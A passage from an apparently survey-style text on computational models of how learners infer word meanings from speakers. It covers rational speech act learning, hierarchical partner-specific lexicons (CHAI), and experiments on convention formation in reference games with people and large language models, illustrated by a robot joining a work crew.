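One remedy is to let the listener be unsure of the lexicon M. It can give every possible lexicon a probability, interpret each word by averaging over the lexicons, and update the probabilities as it hears more. Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013) point out in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* that this leads to a paradox.

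Imagine a toddler who calls cats "dogs", and a parent who knows this and wants the toy cat. The parent who cares only about being understood says "dog", and the toddler brings the cat. The exchange succeeds, and the toddler has heard nothing to suggest that the word was wrong. More generally, a speaker who adapts completely chooses words according to what the listener believes, and the speaker's own lexicon drops out:

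P(w | o, M, listener's beliefs) = P(w | o, listener's beliefs)

The right-hand side is the same for every M. All possible lexicons predict the speaker's words equally well, so hearing those words gives the listener no reason to prefer one lexicon to another.

If the speaker is unsure as well, the speaker needs probabilities for the listener's probabilities, the listener needs probabilities for those, and the calculation soon becomes impossible. The equations also allow an agent to speak one language and understand another, because the lexicon it uses when speaking only has to match the one its partner uses when listening.

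Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by making their agents less than fully rational. Each agent assumes that there is one correct lexicon that everyone should use. It also assumes that everyone else knows this lexicon and thinks the agent knows it too, though in fact the agent does not. Smith and colleagues call this a kind of "social anxiety".

The assumption of one lexicon makes anything a member says evidence about the whole community, whereas a learner that allowed each partner a separate lexicon would have to decide how far one person's usage carries over to the next. The assumption that others know the lexicon ends the regress. It also makes their words informative again, because a speaker who thinks the listener knows the lexicon will choose words by it. The learner can then update its beliefs with

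P(M | D) ∝ P(M) × Speaker(w₁ | o₁, M) × … × Speaker(wₖ | oₖ, M)

where D is the k uses it has observed, each pairing a word with the object the speaker meant, and P(M) is the probability it gave the lexicon at the start. To interpret a new word, it works out what a pragmatic listener would conclude under each lexicon and averages the results, weighting each by P(M | D).

Smith and colleagues think these assumptions are roughly right for a child if the adults around it use a stable lexicon and don't adapt to the child completely. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that how speakers adapt depends on what they think the listener knows. If a crew takes a robot for an experienced fitter, the robot will hear their ordinary usage. If it visibly struggles, they may repeat its mistakes back to it out of kindness.

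### What "tock" means

A constructed example shows how much the learning rule changes what a learner concludes. The crew uses two kinds of fastener, clamps and bolts, equally often. A new robot knows what "bolt" means but not whether "tock" means only clamps or any fastener. It gives each of these two meanings a probability of 1/2. It then hears a fitter say "tock" five times, each time for a clamp.

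One way to score the two meanings is to ask how likely the object was, given the word. If "tock" means clamps only, the object was certain to be a clamp. If it means any fastener, the chance of a clamp was 1/2 each time. The scores after five uses are

clamps only: 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

any fastener: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32

and the probability of "clamps only" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/32) = 32/33.

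Smith and colleagues' rule scores each meaning by how likely the speaker was to use the word, given the object. The fitter wanted a clamp, and "bolt" is false of clamps, so "tock" was the only one of the two words that fit under either meaning. Both meanings therefore score 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the probability of "clamps only" stays at 1/2.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The answer of 32/33 would be right in a vocabulary lesson, where a teacher starts from the word and picks an example at random. On the job, the fitter starts from the part it needs and then looks for a word, so a run of clamps shows only that the job required clamps.

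Now the fitter says "tock" and means a bolt. Under "clamps only", this has probability 0. Under "any fastener", with λ at 1 and no costs, the fitter's scores are 1/2 for "tock" and 1 for "bolt", so the fitter says "tock" with probability 1/3. The robot can be certain that "tock" means any fastener, because the other meaning is ruled out.

Such a use may be slow to arrive, since a fitter who wants a bolt usually has the clearer word "bolt". The robot therefore learns what "tock" means mainly from what the crew calls bolts. A fitter who wants a bolt says "bolt" with probability 1 if "tock" means clamps only, and 2/3 if it means any fastener. After the robot hears five bolts called "bolts", the scores are 1 and 32/243, so the probability of "clamps only" is 243/275, or about 88%.

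In the dinosaur example, by contrast, a single use was enough to favour the narrower meaning, because Frank and Goodman supposed the language had a second word that would also have fitted the dinosaur, so the speaker had a choice. If the crew also had the familiar word "clamp", then calling a clamp a "tock" would have probability 1/2 under "clamps only" and 1/3 under "any fastener", and the five uses would favour "clamps only". The inference therefore depends on which words the learner thinks the speaker was choosing between. Modellers have usually had to supply that list themselves, and *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) explores using language models to generate it.

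### "Some", new words and invented languages

"Some" and "all" are related much as "tock" and "bolt" are. People mostly say "some" when they mean some but not all, so a child who learns from the situations in which the word is used might conclude that this is its literal meaning. Smith and colleagues gave a simulated learner a fixed meaning for "all", left open whether "some" excluded "all", and trained it on cases where "some" described some but not all. The learner still gave substantial probability to the correct, broader meaning, because a speaker with that meaning would have used the same words.

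In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published with the paper, one referee doubted this account and guessed that young children first take "some" to mean "some but not all". Smith and colleagues replied that research on children suggests the opposite. Children seem to learn the literal meaning early, and they often fail to infer "not all" until they are five or older.

The simulated learner also behaved like a child meeting a new word. When children who know the word "ball" are shown a ball and an eggbeater and asked for "the dax", they hand over the eggbeater. Yet they often fail to remember the word afterwards, which would be odd if they had chosen the eggbeater by learning what "dax" means. The simulated learner chose the new object with a probability of about 75%, but its belief about the new word's literal meaning did not shift towards that object. It chose by inferring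 that a speaker who wanted the ball would have said "ball". It added the new word to its lexicon only after repeated exposure. A newcomer on a crew could likewise fetch the right parts by elimination while learning very little vocabulary.

Smith and colleagues then removed the expert. Two agents, each wrongly believing that the other knew the correct lexicon, played a reference game with words that had no meanings yet. After each turn, the speaker saw the listener's guess and the listener learned what the speaker had meant. The agents began at chance and improved quickly. Some pairs formed contradictory lexicons after unlucky early guesses, but they generally recovered.

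In one version of the game, one object came up 80% of the time and the other 20%, and one word took less effort to say than the other. The efficient code uses the easier word for the common object. The reverse code wastes effort but is stable, because an agent whose partner uses it does better to use it too than to be misunderstood. Before they had any evidence, the agents already favored the efficient code, using the easier word for the common object 88% of the time and for the rare object 46% of the time. They favored it because they averaged over the two codes, and speakers of the efficient code choose their words more consistently, so they count for more in the average.

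The listeners took this tendency as evidence that the efficient code was already in use, whereas a fully rational listener would have dismissed it as a sign of uncertainty. Their partners then took each success as confirmation. After 30 turns in each of 300 simulated dialogues, both agents had settled on the efficient mapping in nearly 70% of pairs and on the inefficient one in fewer than 20%. The remaining pairs were inconsistent. The agents kept to these mappings even when asked what they would say if both objects were equally common, so the initial tendency had become part of the words' meaning for them.

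### Explicit and concise speakers

The learning rule depends on an accurate model of how the speaker chooses words, and speakers differ in how they do this. Mayn, in a 2026 doctoral thesis, notes that people vary widely in pragmatic ability, which tiredness or inattention may also affect. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, tested what happens when speaker and learner reason to different depths.

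Their simulated speakers described one of several pictures of coloured shapes by naming its colour, its shape or both. All the speakers knew the true lexicon, but explicit speakers planned for a literal listener, while concise speakers planned for a listener who would reason about their choice of words. A concise speaker might say just "red" to pick out a red circle when a red square was also in view, trusting the listener to realize that "square" would have been the better word for the other picture. With four other pictures in view, explicit speakers averaged 1.24 words and concise speakers 1.09.

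The learners were neural networks. Literal learners matched words to pictures directly, while pragmatic learners adjusted their lexicons on the understanding that the speaker had chosen the words for a reason. Naszádi and colleagues expected matched pairs to do best. They tested each learner with an explicit speaker, and these were the shares of pictures it identified correctly:

| | Learned from explicit speakers | Learned from concise speakers |
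|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Pragmatic learner | 84.8% | 83.2% |

The best result came from a mismatched pair, a pragmatic learner taught by an explicit speaker. Explicit speech helped both kinds of learner by 1.6 points, since a learner can learn about two words from "red circle" but only one from "red". Reasoning about the speaker helped more, by 4.1 points, because a literal learner that hears "red" used for a circle but not for the square beside it will tend to conclude that "red" has something to do with being round.

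The timing of the reasoning also mattered. When Naszádi and colleagues trained a network to interpret language literally and added pragmatic reasoning only for the test, its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.2% with concise speakers and hardly changed with explicit ones, because the lexicon it had learned already contained errors.

These speakers were more explicit than an expert would need, but unlike the parent who said "dog", they always used the true lexicon. A crew that wants to help a newcomer should therefore spell things out in its own vocabulary, not the newcomer's.

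### Language models with different pieces of the plan

In all these models the speaker knows exactly what it is talking about. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied language models that had only partial information. Three "directors" each saw one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks and instructed a "builder", which saw none of these views. On each turn the builder chose one director's instruction and then placed a block, removed one or asked for clarification. The group had 20 turns, and some games started with part of the structure in place.

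VanderHoeven and colleagues gave some builders no special advice. They told others to take each message at face value, and others to consider questions based on Grice's maxims. They also varied whether the builder could use a tool that interpreted each instruction separately and estimated how far it would advance the structure. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the average changes in the share of blocks correctly placed, in percentage points, were:

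| Advice to the builder | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Take messages at face value | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Consider Grice's maxims | 8.7 | −0.1 |

The Gricean advice to think about the speaker helped when the builder also had a tool for testing its interpretations, though the improvement was only borderline statistically significant. Without the tool, the advice did not help. When the more capable GPT-5.4-mini played the directors, the advice made no reliable difference even with the tool. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that these directors already wrote messages that a literal reader could follow.

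All these gains are small. A single builder that saw all three views, and also received three legal moves to choose from each turn, improved the structure by 62.4 points and nearly finished it. When the directors and builder could all see every view but still had to communicate, the gain was only 10.1 points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from communicating, even when no one had private information to share. These were small models, so their scores can't be used to predict how well the largest ones would do.

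VanderHoeven and colleagues argue that a skilled listener can often recover the meaning of a padded or ambiguous message, but cannot find a correct move in an instruction that is false or irrelevant. The games largely supported this. Moves were more likely to succeed when directors described the blocks accurately. When a director whose side was already complete gave an instruction anyway, the GPT-4.1-mini builder's moves succeeded 48% of the time if it obeyed and 73% if it followed someone else. Giving two instructions in one message did almost no harm.

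Replacing the builder with GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of turns that ended in a failed move or a request for clarification from 23% to 9%, but the share with the highest correctness scores rose only from 24.7% to 25.8%. The new builder made legal moves in response to more of the instructions, but those moves were usually not quite right. On a real crew this could be worse than failing, because a supervisor who sees a robot acting smoothly has no reason to ask how it interpreted the message.

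None of the builders learned from one game to the next, so the study tests inference rather than learning. But a learner that treats every speaker as an expert would have the same problem. If a director calls a green block blue by mistake, a learner using Smith and colleagues' rule will count that as evidence about the meaning of "blue".

### When nobody knows better

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption, that others know more, is false when both parties are unsure. They consider it indispensable because, in their model, it is the only reason to learn from other people's words. They argue that the mistake tends to correct itself, because two agents that treat each other's guesses as knowledge soon share a lexicon, and each then knows what the other means.

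This defence works for a pair inventing a language, because any code they share is correct, but it works less well for newcomers to an existing community. If two new robots join the crew in the same week and talk mostly to each other, they may settle confidently on a meaning for "tock" that no fitter uses. A learner could try to estimate how well each speaker knows the language, but that brings back some of the nested uncertainty the assumption was meant to remove.

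Others have tried to assume less shared knowledge. Muhlstein, in *Interactive Communicative Inference*, argues that people must have a way to infer how their partners understand words without assuming that both give the words the same meaning. *Signalling under Uncertainty* (2020) models repeated exchanges between agents that have different expectations about the context.

### The cost of considering every lexicon

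The learning rule compares all possible lexicons, and their number grows very fast with the number of words and things. If each of 50 words may or may not apply to each of 25 things, there are 2¹²⁵⁰ lexicons, or about 1.9 × 10³⁷⁶. *Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?* (Woensdregt, Spike and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the most probable lexicon is NP-hard, even after a single observation. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can always find it in time that grows only polynomially (for example, as the square or cube) with the size of the problem, however fast the computer or big the brain.

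Van Trijp (2022) replies in *On Scaling and Models of Language Evolution* that the result applies only to models in which people learn whole languages at a time, and that researchers have worked with other models for decades. A learner that could settle each of the 50 words separately would have far fewer possibilities to consider, with about 34 million (2²⁵) meanings per word and fewer than two billion in all. But a learner that treats each word in isolation cannot learn about "tock" from how the crew used "bolt", as the robot did.

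Some compromises need less computation. Naszádi and colleagues' networks keep one lexicon and adjust it gradually, so they never list alternative lexicons. They still compare every message the speaker could have sent, which Naszádi and colleagues say is unworkable with a large vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues found that when speaker and listener considered only their few most likely options, they understood each other better and computed less, though again both had started from the same lexicon. In *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) showed in simulations that agents can save computation by signalling trouble and resolving it, though this makes conversations longer.

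Another NIPS referee complained that the 2013 simulations were few and small, and asked whether a learner might do as well by keeping a single lexicon and changing it when communication failed. Smith and colleagues promised to look into this. They said the small scale kept the effects of pragmatic reasoning visible, and that allowing messages of several words had not changed the overall pattern.

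### Messages that do more than refer

Smith and colleagues open their paper with the question "can you close the window?", which a listener should take as a request. Their simulations don't cover such requests, because their agents use words only to pick out objects. The learner on the space station can already do that, but it makes a mistake in what it plans to do.

The variable o in this framework can stand for anything a speaker might be trying to get across, not just an object. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions in which the listener also infers what the speaker knows and wants. Someone who says "about fifty" might not know the exact number, or might know it but think it unimportant, and the listener will form a different opinion of the speaker in each case.

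One could extend the learning rule to the remark "Panel four is loose". Instead of two lexicons, the robot would compare two practices, one in which the crew uses such remarks to request repairs and one in which it uses them only to pass on information. It would then estimate how likely the supervisor was to choose these words under each practice. If panels regularly need fastening but the supervisor never says "Fasten panel four", the robot has some reason to think that this crew uses "Panel four is loose" to request the repair.

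In the simulations, the listener finds out after every turn which object the speaker meant. The robot would lack this feedback, because supervisors do not normally say which plans they meant a remark to produce, so it would have to judge from whatever happened next. It would also need a list of everything the supervisor might have said or done to get the panel fastened, including a nod towards the toolbox, and nobody has written that list.

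## Learning what belongs to one partner and what to the group

Smith and colleagues' simulated learners treated everything they heard as evidence about a single shared lexicon. A robot on a crew can't safely assume this, because it meets the members one at a time, and agents that work together often develop expressions nobody else uses. If the first fitter it works with calls the trestle "the horse", the robot has to decide whether to expect the same word from the next fitter.

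Psychologists study such expressions with the repeated reference game, in which a speaker describes the same few objects to the same listener several times. The objects are often tangrams, abstract figures with no standard names. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) give the example of a speaker who starts with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ends with "martini". Pairs can shorten a description to a word or two after three to six repetitions, and someone who missed the longer descriptions often can't understand the short ones.

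Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) tested how speakers adapt when the listener changes. Speakers described unusual figures to one partner for six rounds, and their descriptions became much shorter. With a new partner who knew nothing of the first conversation, they went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again over the next six rounds. Listeners rarely misunderstood at any stage, so the speakers seem to have judged well how much each partner needed to hear.

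Some of the new partners had witnessed the first conversation. Speakers kept their short descriptions for a partner who had been a silent participant in it. They were less efficient with one who had heard the conversation and seen the figures without taking part, and they treated one who had only heard it much like a complete stranger. The fitters may therefore not count on a robot that has learned from recordings to interpret "the horse" correctly, even if it can.

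### A lexicon for each partner

A learner could ignore who is speaking and keep one lexicon for everybody, which Hawkins and colleagues call complete pooling. It would then have no reason to lengthen its descriptions for a new partner. With no pooling, it would keep a separate lexicon for each partner and carry nothing over, so it would start from scratch with every stranger and never learn the community's language. Their own model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), also gives each partner a lexicon, but it links these lexicons through a picture of the community. It works as follows:

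1. Θ describes the community. For each word, it specifies how common each meaning is among the members. The learner doesn't know Θ, so it gives each possibility a probability, P(Θ).
2. φ_k is the lexicon of partner k. The more common a meaning is in the community, the more likely it is that this partner uses it. P(φ_k | Θ) expresses this.
3. D_k is the learner's record of its exchanges with partner k: what the speaker meant, what the speaker said and what the listener chose. The speaker and listener equations of the rational speech act framework supply P(D_k | φ_k), the probability of that record if φ_k is the partner's lexicon.
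4. The learner updates its beliefs about the partner and the community together:

P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ)

5. A stranger has no record yet, so the learner falls back on what everyone else has taught it about Θ. It works out what lexicon the stranger would have under each possible Θ, and averages the results using its updated probabilities for Θ.

When the learner has little evidence about a partner, the middle term, P(φ_k | Θ), pulls the learner's guess towards the community's usual meaning. With more evidence, the guess depends mostly on the partner's own record. The same term lets one partner's record change the learner's beliefs about other partners.

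The model also gives old exchanges less weight, since memory fades and a partner's usage may change. Hawkins and colleagues print the discount as a multiplier on each probability, but a multiplier that is the same for every lexicon would cancel out when the learner compares them. To have an effect it has to be an exponent:

P(D_k | φ_k) = product over τ of P(d_τ | φ_k)^(β^τ)

Here d_τ is the exchange τ steps before the latest, and β is a number between 0 and 1. In several of the simulations, β is 0.8, so an exchange from ten steps back has about a tenth of the weight of the latest (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

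Discounting old exchanges is useful because the two sides can learn different things from the same mistake. Suppose a fitter asks for the horse, meaning the trestle, and the robot brings the cable drum. Once the robot learns which object the fitter wanted, it concludes that this fitter uses "horse" for the trestle. The fitter, meanwhile, has seen evidence that the robot uses "horse" for the drum. Each may now switch to the other's meaning and misunderstand again. Without the discount, an early mix-up like this could keep interfering with later exchanges.

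### Three fitters and "the horse"

A simplified example shows how the learner's expectation for a stranger changes. On this crew, "the horse" means either the trestle or the cable drum, and the robot needs only one shift with a fitter to learn which one that fitter means. At the start, the robot doesn't know how common each meaning is, so it treats every possible share of the crew using a given meaning, from none to all, as equally likely.

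Suppose that the first n fitters all mean the trestle. If a share s of the crew uses the word this way, the chance of that happening is sⁿ, so the robot now gives large shares more weight than small ones. Averaging over all the shares, it expects the next fitter to mean the trestle with probability

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The table compares this with the two simpler ways of learning.

| Fitters so far, all meaning the trestle | No pooling | Hierarchical learner | Complete pooling |
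|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Two | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Three | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1 |

After three fitters, the hierarchical learner expects the fourth to mean the trestle with probability 4/5. This expectation depends on the number of fitters, not on how often they use the word. If the robot spends a month with the first fitter and hears about the horse every day, it becomes sure of what that fitter means, but its expectation for a stranger stays at 2/3. If the third fitter means the drum instead, the expectation for the fourth is 3/5. A learner that pools completely cannot handle this disagreement well, because it assumes the whole crew shares one lexicon.

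The robot's expectation is only a starting point with the fourth fitter. Suppose this fitter asks for the horse and glances towards a corner, and that such a glance is twice as likely if the fitter wants the drum. The odds in favour of the trestle fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the robot still fetches the trestle, with a confidence of 2/3. On the robot's first day, the same glance would have left the probability of the trestle at 1/3, and the robot would have fetched the drum.

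These figures also depend on what the robot assumes about crews in general. If it is almost certain that crews agree on their words but doesn't know which meaning this crew has chosen, it can learn a great deal from one fitter. To describe such a robot, we can replace the 1 and 2 in the formula with 0.1 and 0.2, and its expectation after one fitter is already 11/12. A robot confident that the crew is split about evenly learns very little. With 10 and 20 in the formula, its expectation rises only to 11/21. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people may likewise generalize differently depending on whether they think they have joined a tight-knit group or one with many novices, but they leave this for later research.

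### Networks of four

Hawkins and colleagues first used their model to explain why descriptions shorten. In a simulation with two objects, a speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener. If the speaker uses one word, the chance of misleading the listener is 45%. If it uses both, the chance falls to about 20% (0.45²), because the listener goes wrong only when both words mean the other object. In about half of cases the two words contradict each other, and the listener ignores them. Using both is therefore worth the extra effort until a few successes make the speaker more certain of what the words mean to the listener. After that, one word is enough. Over 1,000 simulated games, the average length fell from about 1.5 words to about 1.

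They then simulated communities of four agents. Each agent played eight rounds with one partner, then eight with each of the other two, using two objects and four words. They ran 48 such networks for each of the three ways of learning:

- With complete pooling, agents did not lengthen their descriptions for a new partner. Agreement between partners dropped from 99% to 85% after a change, because agents sometimes stuck to what they had learned from the previous partner.
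- With no pooling, agents returned to roughly their original length with every partner. Agreement between agents that were not currently talking to each other stayed near chance.
- With CHAI, agents lengthened their descriptions for the second partner, but later began new partnerships with short labels more often. Agreement spread through the network without falling within pairs.

Hawkins and colleagues varied the models' settings over a wide range to check that the result did not depend on a particular choice. Only CHAI consistently produced both longer descriptions when the partner changed and shorter first descriptions with later partners.

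They tested the same predictions on 92 people recruited online and divided into 23 networks of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three, describing four tangrams in a chat window and switching between speaker and listener. A coloured avatar identified the current partner, and both players saw the intended figure and the listener's choice after every round. The two main measures were the number of words in a description and whether different people's descriptions of the same figure shared any words, apart from common ones such as "the".

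Descriptions became shorter while people stayed with one partner and longer again when the partner changed. But the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous partner, by about 18% if the paper's logarithms are natural. People who were not currently partners increasingly used the same words. Agreement between current partners did not appear to fall after the first change, although complete pooling predicted that it would.

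The lengthening rules out complete pooling, but practice could explain some of the rest, since people may get better at describing tangrams whoever is listening. Hawkins and colleagues' best evidence against this is that members of the same network settled on similar words, while the words differed between networks. Practice alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

The set-up also differs from a learner joining an existing community. All four people were new, and by the second change each new partner had already talked to everyone else in the network. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from partners passing on one another's words. A newcomer to an established community would meet members who already agreed, which should make learning easier, but those members might also have less reason to change their own usage.

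A habit may also come from the job, rather than from the person or the whole group. In another experiment, Hawkins and colleagues gave pairs of people 16 made-up words and eight objects to name. Pairs that never had to distinguish objects that differed only in fine detail, such as two shades of blue, ended with an average of 2.3 words that each covered two objects. Pairs that regularly had to make such distinctions had almost no such words and typically had a separate word for each object. A robot that hears one fitter say "tock" for every kind of fastener should therefore find out whether that fitter ever has to tell clamps from bolts at work. Another fitter with the same work might talk the same way.

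### What the basic model leaves out

Suppose the day shift uses "the horse" for the trestle and the night shift uses it for the drum. After meeting ten fitters from each shift, the robot in the illustration would assign a probability of 1/2 to the next fitter meaning the trestle. This is correct for a fitter chosen at random, but it doesn't help when the robot knows the fitter's shift. Hawkins and colleagues note that an extra layer between Θ and φ_k could represent such subgroups, but their simulations don't include one. The learner would also have to work out which differences between members matter, since shift, trade and length of service might all affect how they talk.

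The players in these simulations and experiments, like Smith and colleagues' learners, got feedback after every round, but crews give feedback only now and then. Hawkins and colleagues expect nods, puzzled looks and requests for clarification to serve the same purpose, but leave these to future work.

Like Smith and colleagues' learning rule, CHAI has a problem with scale, which Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated communities had only two objects and four words.

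### Adapting the weights of a neural network

In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (2019), Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues had already tried a version that could handle ordinary English. They started with a neural network that writes captions for photographs. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, held what the network had learned from many people's captions, so they played the role of Θ. During a game, the program adjusted these weights slightly after every round to fit the current partner, and the adjusted weights played the role of φ_k.

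The training objective had three main parts. The first made the partner's description more probable for the intended picture. The second made the description favour that picture over the others in view, which brought in some reasoning about the speaker's choice of words. The third penalized the program for changing what it would say about unrelated pictures. The program also kept training on earlier rounds and learned from the phrases inside each description, so it could connect a later "two men" with an earlier "two men are sitting on a bench".

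Fifty-seven people each described four very similar photographs to the program in a game, six times per photograph. The program identified 37% correctly at first, compared with 25% for guessing, and reached 93%. A copy that did not adapt stayed only slightly above chance on the same descriptions, so the improvement did not come from people learning to use descriptions the original network could already understand.

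Adapting to one set of pictures reduced accuracy on others by 10% without the penalty, but by only 2% with it. However, staying so close to its starting point also meant that the program reset after every partner. It had a φ_k for each person and a Θ that never changed, so there was no pooling between the people it met. Hawkins and colleagues proposed a slower outer loop that would update the starting weights after many partners, but they did not build one.

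### Following short descriptions and using them

Large language models can adapt without changing their weights, because they can refer back to the whole conversation so far. Researchers have tested many of them in repeated reference games. A model may understand a partner's shortened descriptions but keep its own at full length. It may also shorten its descriptions without adopting the ones its partner uses.

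Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested the first two abilities separately. They replayed 54 recorded games between people, with a model in the listener's place. When the four pictures appeared once at the start and kept the same labels, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eventually identified every picture, as human listeners almost always did. GPT-4 used the history to do this. Without the history, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the human speaker's descriptions got shorter. But with fixed labels, a model can match new words to old ones without using the pictures. When the pictures appeared in a new order each time, GPT-4's accuracy did not reliably improve, starting at 88.9% and finishing at 91.2%.

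As speakers, the models did much worse. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. When Hua and Artzi told them to be brief, the models used fewer words but kept introducing new ones, which forces a listener to interpret each description afresh. They behaved like human speakers only after detailed instructions to reuse words from earlier descriptions and to stop changing a description once it couldn't get any shorter.

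Later work showed that training can produce this behaviour. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from 2,000 television scripts in which a character mentions something again in fewer words. They trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the fuller wording for first mentions and the shorter one for later mentions. In a game with household objects, Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14%. People's descriptions were shorter still, ending at 17.3 characters.

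In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten its descriptions without human examples of shortening. The model wrote four descriptions of a picture for a simulated listener, and training favoured the shortest one that worked. In games with human listeners and photographs, its descriptions became 41% shorter while its success rate rose by about 15%. When training rewarded only success, descriptions got 7% longer, and when it rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than guess. This fits CHAI's account, in which speakers shorten their descriptions because words take effort. But these models were always the speaker, so they could shorten their own descriptions but not adopt a partner's.

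Games in which players take turns as speaker can test for that. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs describe ten tangrams five times each. In the table, overlap is the share of words that two successive descriptions of the same tangram have in common.

| Pair | Correct choices, start to finish | Words per description | Overlap at the end |
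|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice as high |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.3 |

In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. People mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to describe their geometry. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and be brief. Its descriptions became as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved, but mixed pairs still made more mistakes and reused fewer words than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions.

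Other results for pairs of models are less favourable. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues studied 89 human, AI and mixed pairs over four rounds. According to Jones and colleagues, the same player was the speaker throughout, and accuracy in the AI pairs fell. *TRACE* (2026) reports a similar comparison by Zhao and Conwell, in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds but pairs from five leading models formed no comparable conventions. Models can have difficulty even following a partner. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), models tested as overhearers did not consistently improve over the rounds, even with the full conversation available.

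Two models may also use many of the same words for reasons unrelated to their shared history. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, checked this by making artificial pairs from the transcripts, matching a round from one pair with a round from another in which the players discussed the same figure at about the same stage. If partners develop their own names for things, they should have more words in common than these artificial pairs do. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, but this was rare in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, the share was about 98% in both real and artificial pairs.

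In CHAI's terms, GPT-5 seems to have had strong expectations about language users in general (Θ) from its training and very few specific to a partner (φ_k). Any two copies will describe a figure in similar words whether or not they have interacted before. But the measure could hardly have detected a small effect of shared history, because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and almost any two turns that long would have something in common. The GPT-5 pairs also discussed each figure fewer than twice on average, since a game ended whenever the speaker gave away the figure's label. Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs must have learned something during the game, since they went from 56% to 99%, but another pair of copies might have learned the same thing.

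GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better. A second limitation is harder to fix. In these experiments, a model played each game with one partner and remembered nothing of it in the next. The experiments can therefore show what a model learns about one partner, but not whether it would expect a fourth partner to say "the horse" after three others had.

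## Learning by taking part in shared tasks

A robot working with a crew can get some information about what speakers meant from the results of the work, even with no experimenter to reveal it. Suppose the supervisor says "Panel four is loose" and the new robot carries on laying cable. The panel stays loose, and if the robot notices this, it has a reason to doubt its interpretation of the remark. Many researchers think that interpretations generally converge as learners act on them during shared tasks, then rely on them more if the task goes well and less if it goes badly.

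A learner's first guess at what a phrase means is often partly right. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, describe a Flemish two-year-old who sometimes heard parents and day-care staff say "goed weekend" ("good weekend") when parting. At home, the child started saying it before leaving the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. The child had worked out that the phrase was a farewell, but not that it was about the weekend. Beuls and Van Eecke think that children improve such guesses by using them in many different situations. Guesses that help communication grow stronger, and the others change or disappear.

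### Language games

Luc Steels, a computer scientist who uses robots to study the origins of language, turned this idea into an algorithm. In *Social Language Learning*, Steels describes a language game as a routine exchange between two agents about a situation they share. The term comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who treated a word like "ball" as a move that also showed what the speaker wanted done. In Werner's terms, such a move targets plans (S) as well as information (I).

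Beuls and Van Eecke give a recent version of the algorithm in full:

1. A speaker and a listener see the same few objects.
2. The speaker learns which object is the topic. The listener does not.
3. The speaker looks for words that fit the topic better than anything else in view. Each word has a score from 0 to 1 that reflects its past success. The speaker multiplies this score by the margin by which the word fits the topic better than the next-best object, and says the word with the highest result. If it has no suitable word, it invents one.
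4. The listener points to the object that best fits the word, or signals that it doesn't know the word.
5. The speaker signals success or failure. After a failure, it also points to the topic.
6. Both agents update their scores.

The updates are

after a success: used word + 0.1, each competing word − 0.02 × similarity

after a failure: used word − 0.1

A competing word is any other word in the agent's memory that would have picked out the topic. Similarity measures how close the competing word's meaning is to the meaning of the word used, so near-synonyms lose the most. A listener that did not know the word stores it with a score of 0.5. The agents also adjust the word's meaning by moving its typical size, colour and other features a little closer to those of the topic.

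Suppose a fitter calls the trestle "horse", with a score of 1, and the robot has brought the word "stand" from another crew, with a score of 0.6. The two words have the same meaning, so their similarity is 1. The trestle is the topic in all three rounds.

1. The fitter says "horse". The robot doesn't know the word, so the fitter points to the trestle. The robot stores "horse" at 0.5, and the fitter takes 0.1 off its own score for the word.
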